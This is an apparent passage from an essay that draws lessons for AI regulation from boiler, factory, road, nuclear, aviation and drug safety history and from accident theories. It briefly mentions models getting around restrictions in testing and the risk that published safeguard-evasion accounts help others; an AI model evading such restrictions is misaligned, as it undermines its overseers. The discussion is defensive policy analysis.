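Comparisons between places with and without a rule also assume that officials apply the rule, which they didn't in St Louis, Missouri. On 3 April 2017, the bottom of a steel tank gave way at the Loy-Lange Box Company, which used steam to make cardboard. The tank held water at about 330°F under pressure. When the tank opened, the water boiled at once, as in the boiler explosions Marten described. The explosion killed an employee and threw the tank through the roof of a laundry company about 520 feet away, where it killed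 three more people.

Missouri requires boiler inspections but lets cities exempt themselves by passing their own rules, as St Louis had done. Days after the explosion, Claims Journal's *Experts Question Missouri City's Boiler Standards After Blast* reported that the city required a licensed engineer on site instead of periodic inspections. The city's spokeswoman argued that this amounted to constant inspection. The head of the national inspectors' board replied that an engineer could not be objective about his employer's equipment.

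The federal investigation report, CSB's *Pressure Vessel Explosion at Loy-Lange Box Company* (2022), found that the city's own code did require annual inspections. But the company had never registered the tank, and the city never inspected it. Inspectors might have noticed it while checking the registered steam generators beside it, but they checked those only four times in twenty years. Their office was short of staff. It gave priority to home furnaces, which had been killing people with carbon monoxide, and assumed that licensed engineers were looking after the boilers.

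The engineers knew the tank was leaking, but they had dealt with earlier leaks and did not consider this one an emergency. In 2012, a repair company had replaced part of the corroded bottom but left a ring of thin metal around the patch, and a private inspection agency wrongly approved the work. The metal should have been at least 0.22 inches thick, but after the explosion, investigators measured one spot at 0.012 inches.

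The St Louis explosion shows how a study could go wrong by classifying places according to their written laws. The study would list St Louis as a city with annual inspections and count the explosion's four deaths as a failure of inspection. A better study would count the inspections that took place. The city recorded 590 between July 2018 and April 2022, after the explosion, but yearly visits to its 794 registered boilers and tanks would have required almost 3,000. The pandemic caused part of the shortfall. One explosion can't show that St Louis was more dangerous than the rest of Missouri.

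### Factories, railways and compensation

Bartrip notes that Parliament passed Britain's first safety laws for mines and textile factories without a clear idea of how many people were being hurt. The Factory Act of 1833 created a small government inspectorate, mainly to enforce limits on child labour. The act of 1844 added safety rules, chiefly that owners of certain textile mills had to fence off dangerous machinery. The inspectors later published casualty figures, but these can't show what the rules changed because there are no good figures from before the rules.

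The 1844 act could have provided a natural comparison, because it covered moving machinery but not the boilers in the same buildings. In 1851, an inspector reporting a fatal boiler explosion in Scotland explained that he had no authority over it. A fall in machinery deaths while boiler deaths rose would have been good evidence that fencing worked, since both hazards were in the same mills, with the same owners, workers and doctors. But the comparison needs reliable figures on machinery injuries from before 1844.

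On American railways in 1900, about ten employees died for every passenger who died, according to Langlois and colleagues. Joining freight cars was one of the most dangerous jobs because a worker had to stand between them and guide a metal link into place as they came together. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required couplers that joined automatically on impact and brakes that the driver could work from the engine.

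A rule requiring automatic couplers should be testable with injury records, because the couplers remove a particular hazard and should reduce a particular injury. The right comparison is between coupling injuries per worker and injuries the couplers could not affect, such as those from boiler explosions. If both fell equally, the cause was probably something else, such as better medical care. Timing is a harder problem. Railways had years to comply and some fitted the equipment early, so comparing 1892 with 1894 would miss most of the effect.

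Federal rules for locomotive boilers came later. Fitch reports a "noticeable decrease" in explosions after the Interstate Commerce Commission took control of boiler design and inspection, but this is weak evidence because he had only a year or two of figures and gives no rate per locomotive.

Under workers' compensation, the employer pays for a workplace injury whether or not anyone was at fault, and the law lets the employer decide how to prevent the next one. American states adopted such laws mostly between 1911 and 1920. Fitch describes one way these laws could have made boilers safer. An explosion might now lead to heavy claims, so owners bought more insurance, which gave insurers more reason to inspect.

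He predicted that American casualties would fall within a decade, thanks to compensation laws, the work of liability insurers and more considerate employers. Even if he was right, national figures could not show how much each of the three contributed. Because states adopted the laws in different years, economists can compare early and late adopters to estimate the laws' effect. But compensation also gives workers a reason to report injuries they would once have kept quiet about, so recorded injuries can rise even as work becomes safer. Deaths are a better measure because they are harder to leave out of the record.

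### Why some employers asked for rules

Some employers wanted regulation that would also bind their competitors. In 1863, 26 pottery firms in Staffordshire asked Parliament to limit child labour, saying that competition prevented them from limiting it voluntarily. Karl Marx described their petition in *Capital*, as Savage Minds' *AI Regulation and the Intelligence Curse* recounts. He also described mill owners who obeyed the 1833 act and complained about the "immoral competition" of those who evaded it.

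A simple example with invented numbers shows the logic. Two potteries in the same town each earn £100 a week before any of these costs. Treating workers decently costs a pottery £10. A careless pottery saves this money, cuts its prices and takes £5 of profit from a careful rival. But each careless pottery also costs both owners £8, because they hire from the same exhausted workforce and strikes spread between them. One owner's weekly profit is then:

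| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Owner is careful | £90 | £77 |
| Owner is careless | £97 | £84 |

An owner makes £7 more by being careless, whatever the rival does. So both are careless and each earns £84, although each would earn £90 if both were careful. They would not keep a promise to be careful, because each gains by breaking it. A law requiring both to be careful leaves each £6 better off, as long as the penalty for breaking it is more than £7.

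The result depends on how much of the harm falls on the owners. If each careless pottery cost each owner only £4 instead of £8, two careless potteries would earn £92 each, and both owners would oppose the law even though their workers would be just as exhausted. This helps explain why most manufacturers first resisted the Factory Acts. Friedrich Engels thought that workers, trade unions and humanitarian campaigners had forced the early acts on manufacturers. Large firms later accepted the rules, partly because conflict with a big workforce was expensive and partly because the rules were harder on small competitors.

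Savage Minds applies the argument to AI. A company that tests its models for longer releases them later and may lose customers to a rival that tests less. A common rule would remove that disadvantage, but it could also protect the largest companies, which can most easily afford to comply. Because both effects can occur together, a large developer's support for regulation doesn't show whether the regulation is good. A common rule also wouldn't remove the pressure from rivals it doesn't cover, such as companies in another country.

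The argument also suggests that rules are most needed where customers notice a safeguard's drawbacks but not its benefits, because competition is most likely to undermine those safeguards. The steamboats' doctor pump spread before the 1852 act because it didn't slow the boat down. Lowering steam pressure reduced power, so a captain who did it when his competitors didn't could lose passengers to faster boats.

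### Speed limits and seat belts

Andreessen compares AI rules with Britain's red-flag laws, implying that early rules hold back useful machines and achieve little, but those laws are a poor test of that claim. The economist John Quiggin explains on Crooked Timber that the laws were mainly a response to worries about frightened horses, and that England had at most a few dozen cars when Parliament repealed the last of the laws in 1896. Injury records therefore can't show whether a walking flagman would have saved lives in a country full of cars.

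The later history is more useful because Britain abolished a speed limit and then introduced another. Parliament replaced the red-flag laws with a limit of 14 miles per hour, which it soon raised to 20. Drivers increasingly ignored the limit, and Parliament abolished it in 1931. Cars killed more than 7,000 people in 1934, about 70% of them pedestrians and cyclists. In 1935, Britain introduced a limit of 30 miles per hour in built-up areas. This time the police enforced it, and courts issued more than 75,000 speeding fines in the first full calendar year. Deaths fell by more than 700, or over 10%, in the first year.

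The speed limit probably caused some of the fall, since slower cars hit people less hard. But Britain also introduced compulsory driving tests and marked pedestrian crossings at about the same time, so the effect of the limit can't be separated from theirs. A fall over a single year could also be chance rather than a lasting change.

Over the longer term, Quiggin says, yearly road deaths fell from over 7,000 to under 2,000, while deaths per kilometre fell by about 99%. These two figures imply how much traffic grew:

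traffic growth = (2,000 ÷ 7,000) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 29

So people drove about 29 times as far. If the risk per kilometre had stayed the same, Britain would now have around 200,000 road deaths a year. The calculation is very sensitive to rounding, though. A 98.5% fall in deaths per kilometre would imply that traffic grew about 19-fold, and a 99.5% fall would imply 57-fold growth.

Rules explain only part of the fall. Quiggin also lists roundabouts, safer cars, better driver training and improved medical care. The estimate of 200,000 deaths without any safety measures is also unrealistic, because people would have driven less or demanded safer roads long before the toll reached that level.

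American road-death figures show that a safety law's apparent effect can depend heavily on the starting date. Langlois and colleagues give 0.182 deaths per million vehicle-miles for the mid-1920s, 0.060 for 1957, 0.055 for 1967 and 0.034 for 1977. Congress passed the first general safety law for new cars in 1966. The rate changed little in the ten years after 1957, then fell 39% in the decade after the law, which makes the law look effective. But the rate had already fallen by two-thirds between the mid-1920s and 1957 without it. Fuel shortages and a national speed limit in the 1970s also make the law's effect harder to isolate.

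The effect of seat belt laws is easier to test because they target one thing that drivers do. The Australian state of Victoria made wearing seat belts compulsory in 1970, and Quiggin says road deaths fell by 13% in a single year. The best check would be to compare that fall with the change in neighbouring states that had not yet passed a law. A full count should also include pedestrians and cyclists, because drivers who feel safer may drive faster. Across Australia, yearly road deaths have since fallen from nearly 4,000 to just over 1,300 and deaths per kilometre travelled have fallen by 90%, which implies that traffic roughly tripled.

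### Electricity in Britain and America

Leveson gives no injury rates that could settle the old dispute over whether Britain's strict insulation rules held back electric power or prevented accidents.

A lower death toll in Britain would not prove that the rules made electricity safer. If the rules made electricity expensive and fewer people used it, fewer people would die from electric shocks even if British wires were as dangerous as American ones. Comparing deaths per household with electricity would separate these two effects. A fair comparison would also include accidents with the alternatives, such as gas lamps and candles, because households that don't get electric light as a result of the rules may keep using open flames.

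The cost of a safety rule also depends on its design. Elihu Thomson expected safer electrical systems to win customers, but the potters experienced the opposite. Both can be true because a householder who might be electrocuted has a reason to pay for a safer system, while someone buying a teapot isn't harmed by conditions at the factory. Buyers of AI products are in both positions. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its records, but it has less reason to pay for one that is harder to use against someone else.

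### Counting exposure to AI

Judging whether an AI safety rule works requires a measure of exposure, which is rarely available. The number of users is easy to publish, but a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as a company whose agents can move money all night. A more useful measure for agents would be the number of tasks they carry out, sorted by what they can access, such as private files, payment systems or industrial equipment.

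Unless incidents are measured against the number of tasks, a successful rule can look like a failure. Suppose AI agents cause 100 serious incidents in a year while carrying out a million tasks. A new rule comes in, and the next year they cause 150 incidents in ten million tasks. The total has risen by half, but the rate per task has fallen by 85%. If the rule also made companies report incidents they used to keep quiet, the true improvement is even larger.

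Governments could avoid some of the old difficulties by collecting figures before a rule takes effect and keeping the same definition of an incident afterwards. They could also apply the rule to some uses of AI before others, which would provide a comparison group. Without one, a before-and-after comparison would be comparing different products, because AI models change so quickly. Some harms will still be hard to count. Savage Minds points out that factory injuries were fairly easy to observe, whereas AI can affect many people who never use it.

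Injury records are least useful for catastrophes that have never happened. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 5% a year, there would be about a 60% chance of ten years without one. A rule that halved the annual risk would raise that chance to about 78%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be very little evidence that the rule had worked.

Boiler insurers partly solved this problem by counting defects as well as explosions. Between 1906 and 1915, Hartford's inspectors found 1,685,920 defects and called 184,240 of them dangerous. AI developers could similarly count how often a model gets around a restriction in testing. But the proportion of boiler defects called dangerous rose from 9.6% to 12.3% over those ten years, which may mean that boilers were getting worse or that inspectors were getting stricter. Fitch's table also doesn't give the number of boilers inspected.

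## Comparisons with nuclear power, aviation and medicines

People who want to apply established safety methods to AI mostly take them from nuclear power, aviation and medicines rather than from steam. Those three industries document their methods in far more detail. For example, the American government publishes guidance online on calculating how likely an airliner's systems are to fail, while historians had to reconstruct steamboat explosions from newspapers and incomplete official reports.

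The newer industries also do part of their safety work before anyone gets hurt. A company has to persuade a regulator that its reactor, aircraft or drug is safe enough before operating or selling it. But many of these systems began after a disaster, as boiler inspection did. Behrens and Özcan give the example of American dams in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. Congress passed a safety law for federally owned dams in 1978, after several dams failed, including the Teton Dam in Idaho in 1976.

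### How four industries decide what is safe enough

Behrens and Özcan wrote their study for the Centre for Future Generations, a European research organisation. They chose nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines because these industries have well-developed systems for assessing risk, and because their failures, like those of advanced AI, can seriously harm the public and have effects across borders. They described how three jurisdictions regulate each industry, then compared those regulations with the safety policies that AI companies had published by October 2024. They didn't test whether the regulations had reduced injuries.

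| Industry | What a company has to show | Checks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The risk of a reactor accident is low enough | Inspections, updated safety analyses, licence renewals |
| Aviation | Catastrophic failures are extremely unlikely | Audits, continuous monitoring of daily operations |
| Food | The producer controls hazards at critical points, and residues stay below set limits | Inspections, often by private auditors too |
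| Medicines | The benefits to patients outweigh the risks | Monitoring of side effects, factory inspections |

In all four industries, a government agency decides how much risk is acceptable, and companies must prove that they stay within that limit. Companies of the same type in the same country follow the same rules, but methods vary by country. France's limit on the yearly risk of severe reactor damage is a tenth of the American one. British regulators rely less on numbers and ask each operator to show that reducing the risk further would cost far more than it was worth.

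Behrens and Özcan found the reverse in AI, where companies chose their own limits and tests. For example, Anthropic said it would stop developing a model that could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, while OpenAI said it would not release such a model but could continue developing it. These policies change often, so the details matter less than the fact that each company could write its own.

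The study recommends that governments agree on which AI risks matter most and decide how much risk is acceptable. Developers would then have to prove that their systems stay within those limits, and independent inspectors would check the systems before and after release. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* adds that government AI safety institutes and companies should share information and research to develop the limits. This sharing would be necessary because the existing industries' limits depend on data that AI developers don't have.

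### What a one-in-a-billion limit requires

A risk threshold is a level of risk above which a regulator or company considers a product unacceptable. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, uses one for failures that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The average probability of each such failure should be no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

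The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces this figure to Concorde. In the 1960s, British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They wanted Concorde to do better than that, so all its system faults together should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally:

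10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The figure is therefore partly a convention. Nobody had counted the 100 failures.

Nobody can check the limit by flying an aircraft and waiting, either. A billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of individual parts. Suppose an aircraft has two flight computers and needs only one, and each fails once in 50,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of both failing in the same hour is:

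(1/50,000)² = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is within the limit. But if one failure in every thousand comes from a flaw that disables both computers, the chance of losing both is at least 1/50,000 × 1/1,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁸, which is 20 times the limit. The result therefore depends on evidence that the computers don't share a weakness, as well as on how reliable each one is. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure seems.

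The calculation needs to include how often each part fails, how long a fault can stay hidden and which faults can occur together. Even in aviation, the FAA says failure rates are seldom precise, so it accepts a result up to three times the limit. When a system is too new for good data, the FAA wants engineers to make more cautious assumptions and collect data once the aircraft is in service. Meeting the numerical limit is not enough if experience shows the failure can happen.

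AI developers would have trouble with almost every step. Many of an AI model's failures are more like design errors than parts wearing out, and design errors have no stable failure rate. When software is too complex to test fully, aviation engineers rely on a strict development process. They list everything the system must do, check that the list is complete and verify the design against it. Nobody can write a complete list for a model that answers questions on any subject. An AI agent that chooses its own actions is also more like a pilot than a mechanical part, and the FAA considers it unfeasible to quantify pilots' errors.

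Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe how a numerical limit for AI could work. For example, it could prohibit a model from raising, by more than a set number of percentage points, the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. Most companies instead use capability thresholds, which specify what a model must not be able to do without extra safeguards. Koessler and colleagues think a risk threshold is more principled because it directly sets how much risk is too much. But applying their example would require forecasting what criminals will do, with and without the model.

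According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), reliable methods for estimating AI risks do not yet exist. Companies may also underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a limit. The OECD post *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes another worry from discussions at the AI Action Summit, that a precise probability can hide the value judgement behind it.

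Nuclear regulators treat their own risk figures more cautiously than outsiders often assume. Behrens and Özcan write that American operators must demonstrate a risk of severe core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year. At that rate, 100 reactors would have one such accident a century on average. Advisers to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had wanted to make this figure a fundamental goal (NRC, 2000). The commissioners rejected a related proposal, and the NRC told its staff that its safety goals were "goals" and not limits.

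The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases its safety goals on comparisons with everyday risks. One goal is that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. If other accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, a reactor may add an annual risk of one in 2 million. A government could choose a similar goal for AI without new science, but it couldn't yet tell whether a model met it.

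### Peer review among nuclear operators

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Later that year, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations so that their experts could inspect one another's plants, although no law required this. Jack Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about government inspectors, says that the plants fund the institute and that its inspectors are experienced operators who know where to look for problems. The inspectors visit each plant about every two years and report their findings to its managers rather than to the public.

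In a September 2026 article for the Los Angeles Times, David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on the institute's advisory board, recommends the institute as a model for AI. He distinguishes between learning about new risks, which he thinks the institute does well, and punishing companies that break rules. An operator may be more open with an inspector who can't fine it.

Victor and Devanney explain the nuclear companies' cooperation differently. Victor says the companies realised that an accident at one plant would destroy public confidence in all of them. Devanney emphasises financial pressure. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents, operators have to help pay for a serious accident at any plant, and he adds that a plant outside the institute would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If he is right, membership is effectively compulsory,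 and an AI institute without similar pressure might be much weaker.

World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, from around 2010, presents the industry's evidence of success. A typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s and about 91% when the article was written. The average reactor went from about seven automatic shutdowns a year to none, and workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

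Fewer automatic shutdowns probably mean fewer dangerous faults, but the institute was not the only change after Three Mile Island. Government rules, training and maintenance changed too, and the figures don't include reactors outside the institute for comparison. In 2009, an industry witness told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee that radiation from an American commercial plant had not injured any member of the public in over 50 years. That record began two decades before the institute existed, so it isn't evidence of what the institute achieved.

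*Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics* (Cooper, 2011), written after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, argues that reviews after major accidents keep finding severe safety problems that the industry had left unresolved. The Fukushima plant's owner belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which applies the American institute's approach internationally, so peer review does not guarantee that a company will fix a serious weakness.

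Victor wants the largest AI developers in the United States to start a similar body and then expand it to other companies and countries. He would staff it with well-paid engineers of its own, because developers won't want to lend important employees or expose their secrets. He thinks the "embedded evaluators" that Anthropic has proposed would do a similar job but would not be independent enough.

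Competition is the biggest obstacle to this plan. Most American nuclear operators in 1979 were utilities with their own territories, so they lost no business by teaching a neighbour to run its reactor better. AI developers sell to the same customers, and an inspector who learns how one company trains its models could later work for another. Victor himself doubts that any AI incident so far has been alarming enough to bring the companies together. He also thinks the government can no longer credibly threaten stricter rules, a threat that has encouraged other industries to regulate themselves.

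Offshore oil companies also compete with one another. *Safety is not proprietary*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, says that preventing another disaster would require more effective government oversight and, even more importantly, a commitment by the industry to change its own safety culture. An AI institute would similarly need a regulator alongside it, because peer reviewers can advise a company but can't force it to stop.

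### Reporting and investigation in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The FAA responded by inviting pilots and others to report close calls. Many didn't want to admit their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. Its staff remove names and other identifying details, look for patterns and send out warnings. The FAA generally doesn't penalise someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

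The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so it can criticise the FAA's rules as well as the airline and the manufacturer. Companies provide technical experts, but the board decides on the probable cause and recommends changes. It can't impose fines or write regulations.

The clearest evidence for this way of learning comes from particular hazards. After the TWA crash, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and crashes of this kind became much rarer. The overall fall in deaths from flying is weaker evidence, because engines, radar and pilot training also improved. The number of confidential reports is of little use as evidence, because it also rises when pilots trust the system more.

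Ortega, whose work Hatz reviews, uses aviation and nuclear power as models for reporting and investigating AI accidents and near misses. Among other things, he recommends that developers decide in advance which events they have to report. This would make it harder for a company to decide after an embarrassing failure that it wasn't an incident.

A lesson from an aircraft accident often remains useful for decades because airlines keep flying the same design. An AI developer may replace a model before investigators have finished studying it. Lessons about a company's practices, such as whether it gives agents access they don't need, would last longer. Publishing reports about AI can also be dangerous because a detailed account of how someone got around a safeguard can help others do the same. Removing names from reports, as NASA does, wouldn't solve this problem, so an AI reporting system would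 probably need to limit who can read some reports.

Even a good investigation can come too late to prevent another accident. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing more than 300 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight control software to push the nose down. Behrens and Özcan note that Boeing had not given regulators or pilots critical information about the software. Officials suspected the software after the first crash, but airlines kept flying the aircraft until the second, less than five months later. Congress then ordered closer scrutiny of new designs, and in its 2024 guidance the FAA asked manufacturers to document failures and pilots' response times more clearly.

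### Approval before sale for medicines

A company that wants to sell a new drug first tests it in the laboratory and on animals, then on a small group of people to find a tolerable dose. In the larger trials that follow, researchers usually assign patients at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment, so that any large difference between the groups is probably due to the drug. The regulator then decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and may accept side effects in a cancer drug that it would not accept in a headache pill.

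Thalidomide is the best-known evidence for requiring approval before a drug can be sold. From the late 1950s, doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking the manufacturer for more evidence, and the drug did not go on sale there at the time. Some American doctors gave women free samples, but far fewer babies were harmed than in Europe. In 1962, Congress strengthened the approval rules and required companies to prove that new drugs worked.

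This is better evidence than the comparison of boiler deaths in Britain and America, because the drug was the same and its effect was unmistakable. But it is only one drug, and it is famous because the countries that allowed it suffered so badly. Requiring approval also delays good drugs, and people who die waiting for one don't appear in any record of side effects. In the 1970s, some economists argued that the 1962 law had reduced the number of new medicines without making them better.

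Trials before approval can't detect every danger. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial in which 3,000 people take it has about a 74% chance of including no such case. Regulators therefore continue to collect reports after a drug goes on sale and may change their decision. For the same reason, an AI developer can run thousands of tests and still miss a failure that will occur many times once millions of people use the model.

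Behrens and Özcan want AI developers to demonstrate safety before release and keep monitoring their models afterwards, as drug companies do. Demis Hassabis's proposal for a voluntary review of up to 30 days is a much milder version of the same idea.

The comparison with medicines is weakest when it comes to what regulators would approve. A drug has a stated dose and treats a stated disease, whereas people use a general AI model for purposes its developer did not anticipate. The patient who benefits from a drug is usually also the one who suffers its side effects, so a doctor can weigh the two. With AI, one person may benefit from a model while another uses it to steal from a third. A regulator could approve particular uses, such as reading medical scans, much more easily than a whole model.

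Reviewing an AI model before sale may also be too late. A drug in a locked laboratory harms nobody outside it, but Behrens and Özcan point out that thieves could steal an AI model before its release. An approval system for the most dangerous models would have to cover development as well as sale.

### Insurance against AI failures

Governments don't have to do all the checking themselves. Hartford Steam Boiler combined insurance with inspection, and some people hope that insurers could do the same for AI. But boiler insurers had a lot of experience to learn from. Hartford's records of the 170 American explosions in 1880, published in Scientific American, show that 47 of the boilers were in sawmills and other woodworking mills and 18 were on railway locomotives and fire engines.

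If boiler explosions are independent, the random variation in a total of 170 is typically about 13 (the square root of 170), or 8%. Because this variation is modest, an insurer that also knew how many boilers were in use could set a reasonable price and see whether its inspections were helping.

An insurer of AI catastrophes has no comparable record of past losses from which to estimate the risk. For \$1 billion of cover, the expected cost is \$100,000 a year if the yearly chance of a total loss is one in 10,000, but \$10 million a year if the chance is one in 100.

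A boiler explosion in Ohio didn't cause one in Maine, but AI losses may come all at once because so many products share the same model. Selling more policies usually makes an insurer's total losses more predictable, but if all the customers depend on one model, selling more could bankrupt the insurer.

Some insurers cover smaller AI failures. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that cover losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Others want to avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Businesses may therefore be able to insure against a chatbot's mistakes but have no cover for a disaster.

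Supporters of insurance for catastrophes reply that nuclear power faced the same lack of data. Trout, another scholar in Hatz's review, uses nuclear liability law as a precedent for AI. Nuclear law often makes the operator responsible for an accident regardless of who else was at fault, limits how much the operator can owe, and requires insurance or a government guarantee. Insurers can estimate risks by studying how an accident might happen, as aircraft engineers do, instead of waiting for losses. They can also refuse cover to a company that won't allow inspections, even if the price they set is mostly a guess.

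This reply makes a good case for using insurers as inspectors, but a limit on liability leaves someone else to pay for the worst disasters and weakens the developer's reason to prevent them. British boiler insurers sometimes skipped inspections when they had little money at stake, and an AI insurer with a small share of a huge risk could do the same. Nuclear insurance has needed government support for decades. According to the NRC, Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act by 20 years in 2005 and asked for a report by the end of 2021 on whether the act was still needed, including whether private insurance was available.

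AI developers could instead agree to share the cost of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as nuclear operators do. Each would then have a financial reason to want the others inspected. But a company that stayed out could sell its models more cheaply, so a law would probably have to require every large developer to join.

### Industries chosen for their success

Researchers usually choose nuclear power, aviation and medicines because they think safety work succeeded there. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Lessons from relevant sectors for AI safety* (2023) proposes asking which features of regulation in other industries "enable their success". Behrens and Özcan chose industries partly for their well-developed safety systems. Selecting industries for their success is a sensible way to find methods worth trying, but it gives weak evidence of how often those methods work.

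Suppose 20 dangerous industries try to become safe, and 16 of them introduce licences. Four of those 16 succeed, and none of the industries without licences do. A researcher who studies only the successes will find licences in every one and may conclude that they are very effective. But 12 of the 16 industries with licences failed. To discover this, the researcher would have to choose industries without regard to whether they succeeded.

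Behrens and Özcan do discuss the 2008 financial crisis, before which American regulators trusted banks to manage their own risks, and they use the Boeing crashes to show that rules need enforcement. But neither failure was part of their main comparison. Offshore drilling would have been a useful addition, since American companies needed government permits to drill and the Deepwater Horizon rig still exploded in 2010.

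Success can also depend on whether the public can do without a technology. Passenger airships disappeared after a series of disasters that ended with the Hindenburg in 1937, so people looking for a model for AI regulation don't study airships. Aeroplanes survived partly because they became safe enough for people to keep buying tickets. Such pressure from customers works only if they bear the risk and can refuse it. Passengers could avoid the risk of airships by not flying in them, but an AI-assisted cyberattack could cut power to a hospital whose patients have never used AI.

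## Theories of why accidents happen

Whether a method from nuclear power or aviation would work for AI depends partly on why accidents happen. If they happen because parts break, developers should build better parts and add spares. If they happen because parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, spares may not help and can make things worse. The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some technologies are bound to have serious accidents, whereas a group of researchers at Berkeley found organisations that seemed to avoid them. Nancy Leveson disagrees with both and treats accidents as failures of control.

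### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after he studied Three Mile Island, Perrow sorted technologies by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. When interactions are complex, parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to intervene.

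| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Most assembly lines | Dams |
| **Complex interactions** | Universities | Nuclear power plants |

Perrow expected the worst accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, even if they are rare. In a university, which is complex but loosely coupled, someone usually corrects a timetabling mistake before it hurts anyone. Engineers know what to watch for in a dam, even though it is tightly coupled and can fail suddenly.

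At Three Mile Island, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but maintenance staff had left two valves closed, so the water couldn't get through. Pressure rose in the reactor and a relief valve opened, as it should, but then stuck open. A control room light suggested that the valve had shut, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to shut. Another instrument suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow wrote that "the system caused the accident, not the operators," as quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019).

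Perrow's pessimism rests on a dilemma about who should be in charge. Tight coupling calls for central control, because people have to respond at once and in a rehearsed way, but complex interactions require people on the spot to work out what is happening and improvise. He thought no organisation could do both. Extra safety devices don't remove the dilemma, since each device is one more part that can interact with the others.

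For AI, the theory predicts that risk depends heavily on where people use a model. A model that drafts letters is loosely coupled to the world if someone reads each letter before sending it. Agents that trade with one another or adjust a power supply within seconds would be both complex and tightly coupled. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) develops scenarios of this kind for electricity grids and social welfare, and finds many ways harm could emerge from interactions between agents. The scenarios provide no evidence of how often such harm would occur.

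Perrow's theory also suggests a remedy, which is to loosen the coupling. A bank can do this by holding an agent's payments for an hour before sending them, even if it understands the agent no better. But the theory is hard to test because Perrow gave no scale for complexity or coupling. Anyone can call a system complex after it has failed, or say that a system that hasn't failed will do so eventually.

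### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s and 1990s, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that run dangerous technology with very few serious errors. AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019) describes their work and looks for lessons for AI. The original research covered a nuclear power plant, air traffic control and a nuclear aircraft carrier. Most theories of the time assumed that organisations learn by trial and error, but according to *Organizing for Reliability*, the researchers became interested in groups whose first error could end any chance to try again.

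Their findings suggest one answer to Perrow's dilemma: authority can shift as conditions change. On an aircraft carrier, officers normally give the orders. When the pace picks up, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, and a junior sailor who sees something wrong on the deck can stop a landing. SINTEF's *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a Norwegian survey of accident theories, summarises the idea as "organisational redundancy and spontaneous reconfiguration". Redundancy means that people's duties overlap, so one person can catch what another misses.

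Such organisations also investigate small irregularities before they cause harm, value maintenance as well as new work, and respond to failures without relying mainly on blame. The theory therefore predicts that an AI company can reduce accidents by changing how it works, for example by rehearsing how to shut down a model and letting any engineer halt a training run that looks wrong.

There are good reasons to doubt that this would be enough. The researchers chose organisations with excellent records, so their findings have the same weakness as comparisons with industries chosen for their success. Landing on a carrier may also be less tightly coupled than it looks, since a pilot can abandon the approach and try again. If so, carriers' success doesn't refute Perrow's theory. Carrier crews also repeat the same task thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, whereas an AI company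 may replace its main product several times a year. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a set of rough notes on whether AI companies could use this research, reached no strong conclusion.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) criticises both normal accident theory and high reliability theory for vague concepts and for confusing reliability with safety.

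### How a reliable system can be unsafe

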